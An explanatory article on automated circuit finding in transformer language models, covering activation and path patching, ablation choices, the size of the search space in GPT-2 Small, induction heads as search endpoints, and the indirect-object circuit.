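# Automated Circuit Finding in Transformers and the Use of Induction Heads as Endpoints of the Search

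## Transformers as graphs and the size of the search

Automated circuit finding is a family of methods for locating the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. The networks here are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A *circuit* is a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for most of one behaviour. Researchers traced the first circuits in language models by hand, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as slow and difficult to scale. Since 2023, algorithms have done much of the searching.

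An automated circuit search needs an anchor, or *endpoint*, because the connections between components give even a small transformer far too many candidate circuits to test one by one. The endpoint can be the model's output, the part of the input that varies, or a component inside the model whose role researchers already know. That component is often an induction head, an attention head that continues a sequence from earlier in the text.

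### Tokens, logits and layers

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A competent model gives "are" a higher logit than "is" after the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", and a lower one after "The key on the cabinet". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses this pair of prompts to illustrate what a circuit is. The pair is convenient because the prompts differ by only one word.

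Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between token positions, and one *MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer*, which transforms the information at each position separately. The example prompt ends in a singular noun, "cabinet", so the model can favour "are" only if some head moves the information that the subject is plural from "keys", three tokens back. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has twelve layers of twelve heads, for a total of 144 heads and twelve MLP layers (*MechRL*, 2026).

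### Why every component connects to every later one

Components in a transformer combine their outputs by adding them up. At each token position the model keeps a running sum, the *residual stream*. A component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer L as

stream = embedding + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to L.

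The attention output is itself a sum. Standard code concatenates the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives the same result. Each head can therefore count as a separate term. By the end of GPT-2 Small, the residual stream at any position is a sum of 157 terms: the embedding, 144 heads and twelve MLP layers.

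So a head in the ninth layer receives a second-layer head's output as a separate term, without the layers in between having to pass it on. Elhage and colleagues express the link as "virtual weights", the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later one's input matrix. These weights measure how much the later component picks up of what the earlier one added, which may often be very little. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that has hundreds to tens of thousands, so two heads can easily use separate parts of it and never interact. The connection still exists in principle, so a search has to rule it out.

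The terms in the sum are not perfectly independent, because the model rescales the stream before each component (layer normalisation) by a factor that depends on the whole sum. Most circuit work treats this factor as fixed for a given input, which Barez and colleagues call a good approximation.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head does two separable things. It first computes a *query* vector for the current position and a *key* vector for every position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head places on that position. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, with x for the stream and W for learned matrices, the attention pattern is

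A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x).

This is the query-key part, and it settles where the head looks. The head also computes a *value* vector at each position, averages these according to A, and maps the result back into the stream. Its output at position i is

W_O W_V Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ.

The product W_O W_V is the output-value part, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. To help with the example, a head would need a query at "cabinet" that matches the key at "keys", and an output-value part that passes on the information that "keys" is plural.

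Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the two parts separately. They imagine running a transformer that has attention heads but no MLP layers, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

The split also lets an earlier component influence a head in three ways. It can feed the query (Q-composition) or the key (K-composition), which changes where the head attends, or the value (V-composition), which changes what the head moves.

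### Nodes, edges and circuits

A transformer is easily described as a graph. A *node* is a component such as a head or an MLP layer, and an *edge* is what one node's output contributes to another node's input. Edges run only forwards, from the embedding towards the logits, and a circuit is a subset of edges that still connects the two. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the level of detail is a choice. Researchers may treat a whole head as a node, give its query, key and value inputs separate nodes, go down to single neurons, or make a copy of each node for every token position.

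### Patching and ablation

To learn which parts of the graph matter for the choice between "are" and "is", researchers interfere with the model while it runs. Their basic tool is *activation patching*, where an activation is the set of numbers a component puts out on a given prompt. It takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as follows:

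1. Run the model on the *clean prompt*, "The keys on the cabinet", and store the activations.
2. Run it on the *corrupted prompt*, "The key on the cabinet", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one.

If the third run moves back towards "are", the component carries information about whether the subject is plural. To say how far it moves, one needs a *task metric*. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Zhang and Nanda rescale it:

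effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the clean run gives a difference of 3, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 0.5, the effect is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, so the patch has restored half of the behaviour.

Researchers disagree on the best metric. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because probability can overlook components that push against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues came to prefer *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, and it cannot go negative. A subgraph's logit difference, by contrast, can exceed the full model's, which can cause problems for a search that tries to match the two.

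Patching can also run in the other direction, where a corrupted activation is put into the clean run to see whether it breaks the preference for "are". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean activation tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and inserting a corrupted one tests whether it is necessary. If two heads each bring the plural forward and either is enough, corrupting just one hardly moves the metric because the other still supplies the plural, so both heads look useless. Restoring either one in the corrupted run reveals its effect. If the model needs both heads at once, restoring just one achieves nothing, but corrupting either damages the behaviour.

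Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of redundancy, in which backup heads become active when researchers disable the main one. In a study they cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the main head was still detectable but looked much less important than it was.

*Ablation* is the general name for removing a component's contribution. Since the model expects some number in that place, the researcher has to choose a replacement:

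- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the component's average over a dataset.
- *Resample ablation* uses its value on another prompt, such as the corrupted one. This is the same operation as patching a corrupted activation into a clean run.

Zero has no special meaning inside a transformer, and Hanna and colleagues repeat a warning that zeroing can push activations outside their normal range and break the model even where the component was unimportant. Conmy and colleagues prefer to substitute values from another, corrupted prompt because more interpretability projects had used them. But Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Both "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet" call for a verb, so patching will miss any component that detects that a verb comes next, since it behaves the same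 on both.

These choices affect results, sometimes a lot. Zhang and Nanda looked for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 Small. When they corrupted the subject of the sentence with random noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. That peak was no longer prominent when they swapped in a different subject instead. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many adjacent layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, the swap gave more concentrated effects than noise did. Bayat Makou and colleagues caution that the type of ablation may also change which circuit a search recovers from the same model on the same task.

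Patching a whole node alters everything downstream of it. Testing an edge calls for something narrower, *path patching*, which changes only what travels from one chosen component to another. Hanna and colleagues give a formula that covers any set of edges at once. The input to a node v is

Σᵤ [ iₑ · zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) · z′ᵤ ],

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes u, e is the edge from u to v, zᵤ is the output of u in the current run and z′ᵤ its stored output on the corrupted prompt. The switch iₑ is 1 if the edge belongs to the candidate circuit and 0 if it does not. With every switch at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every switch at 0 it is the model on the corrupted one. Any setting in between takes a single run to test. How closely that run reproduces the full model's behaviour is the circuit's *faithfulness*.

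### Counting the candidates

Testing one candidate is cheap, then. The trouble is how many there are. Take only the heads of GPT-2 Small. Twelve layers make 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each pair of layers contains 12 × 12 pairs of heads, which comes to 9,504. Every later head has separate query, key and value inputs, so the number of edges is three times that, 28,512. The embedding, the MLP layers and the logits add the rest:

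| From | Into | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier heads | Query, key and value inputs of later heads | 28,512 |
| Embedding and earlier MLP layers | Query, key and value inputs of heads | 2,808 |
| Embedding, heads and earlier MLP layers | MLP layers | 1,014 |
| Embedding, heads and MLP layers | Logits | 157 |
| | **Total** | **32,491** |

Hanna and colleagues give the same total, and Conmy and colleagues round it to 32,000. A candidate circuit can include or exclude each edge, so there are about 2 to the power of 32,000 possible subgraphs, a number with more than 9,600 digits.

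Testing each edge separately would take 32,491 patched runs, which is a lot of computation but possible. It would also miss the redundant heads described above, which show up only when both are disabled together, and testing every pair of edges would take about 528 million runs. Larger models are harder still to search, because the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion parameters, has 3.88 million edges according to Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Dividing a model into smaller units also increases the number of edges, and *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives this as the reason edge-based methods usually stop at whole heads and MLP blocks.

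There is also unlikely to be a shortcut that always works. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many questions about finding circuits are NP-hard. One such question is whether a network contains a circuit, within a given size limit, that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer every case of an NP-hard question in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The difficulty remains when the network is shallow, and for many of the hard questions even approximate answers are intractable. The proofs concern the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as units, so finding circuits in a particular trained transformer could be easier.

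*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports on 330 circuits that an automated search found in GPT-2 Small under varying settings, all for one task about comparing years. Only 464 of the graph's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Edges that the search never picked could still matter, but the figure suggests that a behaviour may use only a small part of the graph. Nobody knows in advance which part, so practical methods accept a good circuit without checking that it is the best.

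### The workflow and its automated step

Conmy and colleagues reviewed how earlier researchers had found circuits by hand and recognised a common procedure in three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a metric. For verb agreement this means many pairs like "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", with the logit difference between "are" and "is".
2. Choose the graph, meaning what counts as a node and which connections count as edges.
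3. Patch, again and again, to remove every node and edge that the behaviour does not need.

One example is a study by Hanna, Liu and Variengien of how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Their metric was the probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and their corrupted prompts gave the model no reason to favour particular years. By patching, they first found late MLP layers that make the larger numbers more likely, then worked back to earlier heads that identify the starting year. In practice, researchers repeat the three steps several times, with slightly different prompts or a finer graph, until the explanation satisfies them.

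The third step takes the most patience and the least judgement, and researchers automated it first. Conmy and colleagues used ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards through the graph. A person still had to choose the behaviour, prompts, metric and graph, and work out what each surviving component does.

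## How induction heads work and how they are detected

A search is easier to set up and interpret when it involves components whose role is already clear, and the induction head is the standard example. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. It depends on an earlier head, the *previous-token head*, and the two form a small circuit found in many language models.

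### From "Durs" to "ley"

Take the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and suppose the model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". (Real models may cut the name differently.) The prompt then has six tokens, and the previous-token head adds a mark to each position after the first:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Vernon | Durs | ley | and | Petunia | Durs |
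| Mark | – | Vernon | Durs | ley | and | Petunia |

The prediction of "ley" comes about in three steps:

1. In an early layer, the previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. Position 3 now holds both the token "ley" and a mark that "Durs" came before it. The two occupy different subspaces of the stream, so a later head can read either one without the other.
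2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 6 from the current token, "Durs", and its keys from the marks. Only position 3 carries the mark "Durs", so the head attends there. It passes over position 2, where the first "Durs" stands, because the mark at that position is "Vernon".
3. The head's output-value part reads the token at position 3, which is "ley", and raises the logit of "ley".

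If no mark matches the query, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing. The circuit doesn't depend on what "Durs" or "ley" means, so it works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention score depends only on the residual stream at the two positions being compared. Before the first layer runs, position 3 holds "ley" and nothing about its neighbours, so a first-layer head cannot distinguish this "ley" from the one in "Presley". A one-layer model can still memorise that "ley" often follows "Durs", but it cannot apply the general rule.

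Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each key is a blend of the key at its own position and the key one position back:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets σ(α) somewhere between 0 and 1. The blend gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would normally supply. Ordinary one-layer models never became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models with smeared keys did, and two-layer models with smeared keys improved earlier in training than ordinary ones.

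A previous-token head has to find its target by position, whatever the tokens are. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, worked out how two such heads do it in a model with 127 million parameters. The model encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, by an angle proportional to the position. In these two heads the queries and keys are almost the same for every token, so the score depends only on the distance Δ between two positions:

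score(Δ) = Σₚ aₚ cos(θₚΔ − φₚ).

Pair p rotates by θₚ per token, and the learned weights determine aₚ and φₚ. In the pairs that rotate fastest, φₚ makes the sum peak at Δ = 1, the previous token. Zeroing those pairs in one head reduced its average attention to the previous token from 0.99 to 0.08.

### K-composition in the attention score

The previous-token head changes what the induction head's keys contain, which makes this a case of K-composition. To see it in the formula, write eⱼ for the embedding of the token at position j, and P for the previous-token head's output-value product W_O W_V. Since that head puts nearly all its attention on the position before, the stream that reaches the induction head at position j is roughly

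xⱼ ≈ eⱼ + P eⱼ₋₁ + (output of other components).

The induction head's score from position i to position j, before the softmax, is xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ. Taking the query from the current token alone and inserting the sum above into the key gives

score(i, j) ≈ eᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K eⱼ + eᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K P) eⱼ₋₁ + …

The term with P compares the current token with the token *before* position j. For i = 6 and j = 3, both tokens are "Durs". The head works as an induction head if the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K P gives a high score whenever the two tokens are the same.

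Elhage and colleagues checked this with eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some mix of tokens matches itself, so a matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues matches tokens with themselves on average. The induction heads in their two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues here, and also in the matrix that maps attended tokens to logits, as copying requires. This is good evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

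To find which pairs of heads interact, Elhage and colleagues defined a *composition score*. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖),

where W_QK is the later head's W_Qᵀ W_K, W_OV is the earlier head's W_O W_V, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head's keys pick up nothing from the subspace the earlier head writes to, and it cannot exceed 1. Transposing W_QK gives the score for Q-composition, and replacing it with the later head's own W_O W_V gives the score for V-composition. Random matrices also overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the amount one would expect from random matrices of the same shape.

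The score is computed from the weights alone, so it measures how well placed two heads are to interact. Patching is needed to test whether they do so on a given task. The score is also easy to miscompute. The original diagram of composition scores showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads and almost nothing else. Elhage and colleagues later found that, because of a bug, their code had computed a different quantity that happened to respond strongly to induction. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

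Some models produce the same result with a different mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of "pointer arithmetic", which uses Q-composition. In the example, an earlier head would attend from the second "Durs" back to the first and copy its position, 2. The induction head would shift that position forward by one and attend to position 3. A search that traces only the keys of an induction head would miss this mechanism.

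### Tests on repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour because the mechanism is much harder to read from the weights in larger models with MLP layers. They show the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (*prefix matching*), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (*copying*). In real text, a head might succeed in other ways, such as attending to "ley" merely because it is a plausible successor to "Durs". The test uses random tokens because such associations don't help predict them.

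Fittschen and colleagues use 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. With A[i, j] for the attention from position i to position j, the usual scores are:

- **Prefix-matching score:** the average of A[128 + t, t + 1]. Position 128 + t holds the second copy of token t, and position t + 1 holds whatever followed the first copy.
- **Previous-token score:** the average of A[i, i − 1].
- **Copying score:** a measure of how far the head's output raises the logits of the tokens it attends to.

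Fittschen and colleagues count a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score exceeds 0.3, and as a previous-token head if its previous-token score exceeds 0.5. Chance level is 1/128, or about 0.008, so both thresholds are far above what an untrained head would reach. The thresholds are still conventions, and Olsson and colleagues point out that heads form a continuum, although a clear group scores well above the rest.

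Neither threshold takes copying into account, and a head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies repeated text literally and scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another head, which helps to translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, possibly because later layers process its output further. Their models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These are not induction heads by the definition above, but a test of attention alone would count them as induction heads.

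### What a score cannot show

An attention score measures where a head attends on artificial text. It doesn't show whether the head is necessary for the model's behavior, and a head with a score near zero may still contribute to induction.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) describes a head in the fourth layer of OLMoE, an open model that uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. The head never showed the induction pattern during training, but removing it cut the model's accuracy on random-token induction by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads from the same layer. The loss is large given that the full model gets only about 5 per cent right on this test. The head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence, and Xu takes this to be the step that locates the earlier A. The two-head circuit described above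 has no separate step for this, so OLMoE probably relies on more than that circuit. Xu observed the effect in only one model.

The model of Fittschen and colleagues also depends on the MLP layer in its first block, which cannot be detected from attention scores. This layer writes nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads need that constant to attend by position alone. Setting the layer's output to zero lowered a previous-token head's score from 0.99 to 0.03 and an induction head's from 0.70 to 0.03. Setting it to its average gave scores of 1.00 and 0.80. The layer would therefore look indispensable to these attention patterns under zero ablation but almost irrelevant under mean ablation.

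Establishing a causal role requires an intervention. Fittschen and colleagues trained a "donor" model on 100 million words of English, reset its embeddings, output layer and tokeniser, and trained it again on 30 million words. The donor learned faster than a model starting from random weights. They then copied the donor's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a randomly initialised model, which gained 79 per cent of the donor's advantage. The first layer with six random heads gave 37 per cent. When they replaced the selected parts of the donor with random weights, only 6 per cent of the advantage remained.

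The copied weights could still have carried some other knowledge of English, so the researchers wrote an induction circuit into a random model by hand, using statistics measured on the donor but none of its weights. After the same training, this model did as well as the donor. This result strongly supports the mechanism, at least in a model of this size, though the handwritten circuit includes first-layer components that the simple two-head picture leaves out.

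### Discovery and emergence in training

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021, in a two-layer model without MLP layers. Several second-layer heads attended to earlier instances of the next token, and the researchers confirmed this pattern on a random sequence repeated three times. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then trained similar models and replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent of the loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65 per cent: when the current token is A, attend to the token B that followed an earlier A. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. Chan and colleagues later examined induction heads more rigorously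 with a method called causal scrubbing.

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of log-probability) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed during the same period. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" after earlier uses of the name, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

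Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of any size. The evidence is strong for small models without MLP layers, where removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. They had no such ablations for their large models, where the evidence is mainly that in-context learning improves at the same time as induction heads form. Something else that forms at that time could explain part of the improvement.

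Later experiments have also found that induction appears suddenly. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained models with one, two and three layers, with three random seeds each. The one-layer models stayed near zero on induction, while the deeper models improved abruptly after about 8,000 to 24,000 training steps. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports that previous-token heads and induction heads emerged at the same time in a small model, just as its loss fell.

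In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that has to recall which label followed a given item. They proved that training moves its weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is, and in experiments only three of these mattered at the end. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the final item against those copied items, and the last outputs the label. When they let only these three change, the induction head formed slightly sooner than in the full model. In this reduced setting they also proved that the three emerge in a fixed order, and that the time this takes grows with the square of the context length. The proofs assume that the weights start at zero and that the model sees the whole data distribution at every step, so they describe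 an idealised case.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found no burst of unusually repetitive text that would explain the jump. The training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, and examples from earlier or later stages worked just as well when the researchers moved them into the critical window. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in that window.

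The heads that perform induction can change during training. Xu tested every head at successive checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters. Induction appeared within the first few per cent of training in all three, but of the heads that showed it either at first or at the end, only about a third showed it at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had lost the pattern completely by the end. Each model had a single training run, so the exact turnover may differ elsewhere, but a list of induction heads from one checkpoint is unsafe to reuse at another.

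### Why the pair suits a search

A program can recognise previous-token heads and induction heads by their attention patterns. In a plot of attention with one row per position, a previous-token head's attention forms a line just below the diagonal. When the input is a block of K tokens repeated once, an induction head's attention forms a parallel line K − 1 places below the diagonal, in the rows of the second copy. Screening a whole model for candidate endpoints therefore takes little compute.

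A search should also find the connection between the previous-token head and the induction head. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads from their donor, an induction head's prefix-matching score dropped from 0.70 to 0.01. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) also reports that removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced induction accuracy to zero in two of three models and nearly to zero in the third, OLMoE, although removing random heads from OLMoE caused much of the same drop.

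This arrangement appears in many models. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they trained with more than one layer, and Tom Lieberum, an outside researcher, found likely ones in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. In diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens and can use text on both sides, Catruna and Radoi found that previous-token and next-token heads both feed the induction heads. Barez and colleagues note that larger models have more complicated versions. The positions of the heads also vary. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model three times from the same initial transformer weights, with different embeddings and data order, and no induction head appeared in the same place twice, so a search has to locate the heads again in each model.

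Induction can also expose a weakness in fast search methods that estimate a component's importance from gradients. When an induction head puts almost all its attention on one position, its softmax is saturated, so a slight change to the key barely alters its attention. Elhage and colleagues warn that a gradient-based method may then assign little importance to the token before the attended one. In the example, that token is the first "Durs", which the head needed to find "ley".

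## Fixing the ends of a circuit and tracing backwards

A researcher who fixes an endpoint in the graph can search a transformer in steps, first finding the few components that feed the endpoint, then the components that feed those. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small this way, starting at the output.

### Output, input and known heads

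The task metric fixes the output end. If the metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", a component that raises both logits equally has no effect on it, so the search leaves that component out. The choice of prompts also affects what the metric measures. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) gives the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. The logit difference between the two names reflects what the model has learned about animals, but also how common each name is. If half the prompts ask for the smaller animal instead, the more common name is wrong as often as it is right, and its advantage cancels out in the average.

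The difference between the clean and corrupted prompts fixes the input end of the circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", which it continues with another number 88.1 per cent of the time. They then corrupted the input to attention head 5.6 (head 6 in layer 5, both counted from 0). Adding random noise to the number lowered that figure to 82.5 per cent, while swapping in a different number lowered it only to 88.0 per cent. The head probably helps the model detect that a number is present, regardless of its value. The head therefore looks relevant when noise is added, but a search based on swaps picks out only heads that use the number's value.

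A known head inside the model can serve as one end of the circuit. The researcher looks for the components that feed its query, key or value, or for later components that use its output. This requires knowing what the head does and which of its inputs matters at which token.

Every patching experiment uses a metric and a pair of prompts, which fix its output and input. It can also fix a known head, though ACDC, for example, does not.

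### How much an endpoint saves

Suppose the known head is in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The only heads that can feed its key are the 5 × 12 = 60 in layers 0 to 4, whereas the whole model has 28,512 head-to-head edges. The embedding and five MLP layers bring the number of candidates to 66.

Fixing the output end narrows the search similarly. Of the 32,491 edges in the graph, 157 lead into the logits, and 144 of those come from heads.

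Fixing the input end of the circuit reduces the number of positions to search. For the prompt "The organization estimates that 40-", the clean and corrupted versions have the same first four words. GPT-2 attends only backwards, so its activations at those words are identical in both runs and patching them changes nothing. If each word, the number and the hyphen are one token each, the search covers two positions instead of six, or 288 pairs of a head and a position instead of 864.

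The number of candidate edges grows again after each step, because each head the search finds becomes a new target with three inputs of its own. Suppose the search keeps two of the 60 heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 2. The first has 48 earlier heads and the second has 24, so the next round has 3 × (48 + 24) = 216 candidate edges. The number grows faster when the search starts from the logits, because the first heads it finds tend to be in late layers and so have more heads before them. If every head became a target, the search would test all 28,512 edges between heads, as many as an exhaustive search. Tracing backwards requires few tests only if a few heads stand out at each step and the researcher can ignore the rest.

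### Path patching in four passes

Patching a whole head cannot show whether it feeds another one directly or through a third. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two cases. They choose a *sender*, which is one head, and one or more *receivers*, such as the key input of a later head. The test takes four forward passes:

| Pass | Prompt | Held fixed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
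| A | Corrupted | Nothing | Store all activations |
| B | Clean | Nothing | Store all activations |
| C | Clean | The sender at its value from A, all other heads at their values from B | Record what the receivers would now compute |
| D | Clean | The receivers at the values recorded in C | Let everything after them run normally and read the metric |

In pass C, all the other heads keep their clean outputs, so the sender's change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers in between, which the model recomputes. In pass D, the altered receiver affects the rest of the model as it normally would. A large drop in the metric from pass B to pass D means that the behaviour depends on this connection. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

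A "direct" effect in this sense includes routes through MLP layers. This definition is looser than the one used to count edges above, where each MLP layer is a node. To exclude those routes, a researcher has to freeze the MLP layers in pass C as well.

Passes A and B need to run only once per pair of prompts, while C and D run again for every sender. Testing the 60 possible senders to a layer-5 key therefore takes 2 + 2 × 60 = 122 passes per pair. Faster versions of path patching reduce this number.

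Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method from one sender to any set of paths. Their example is a small network with two functions, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own label produces

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

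To test whether f₁ uses f₀, one sets x₃ to the corrupted input and leaves the other three clean. If the output stays the same, that path doesn't matter on these inputs.

The same trick can test a whole proposed circuit. The paths in the circuit receive the clean input and all others the corrupted one. The score is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the outside paths corrupted) / (average change with every path corrupted).

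Wang and colleagues corrupt one connection and look for damage. This test corrupts everything outside the circuit and succeeds if there is none.

### The indirect-object circuit, from the output back

Wang and colleagues studied prompts that call for an indirect object, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". Their metric was the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts and gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. The corrupted prompts had the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and none was the obvious answer.

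Wang and colleagues tested every head at the last token, "to", with the logits as the receiver. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend from "to" back to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that token. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers passed names through each head's output-value part alone. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They called the three heads *name-mover heads*.

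Corrupting heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These *negative name movers* attend to names as the name movers do, but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later identified 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes.

A name mover copies whichever name it attends to, so the next step was to find what directs it to "Mary" and away from "John". Wang and colleagues focused on the queries at "to", one of the heads' three inputs. They set aside the values because the heads seemed simply to copy the names, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably holds little about the task. Path patching found four heads that feed the queries: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers corrupted all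 four connections, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers named these four heads *S-inhibition heads* because they inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence.

These heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where it stands. To find out, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with other names, with the first two names in swapped positions, or with both changes. The resulting logit differences fit a simple sum, with an average error of 7 per cent of the original value:

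logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name.

Here "position" is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed. "Name" takes the same values for the name signal, or 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal.

The S-inhibition heads mostly attend from "to" to the second "John". They don't attend to the first "John", so something else must carry its position forward. Wang and colleagues traced the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John" back to four heads. Two of these, 0.1 and 3.0, which they called *duplicate-token heads*, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token after the first "John". This is the attention pattern of an induction head, and both heads also passed the test on repeated random tokens.

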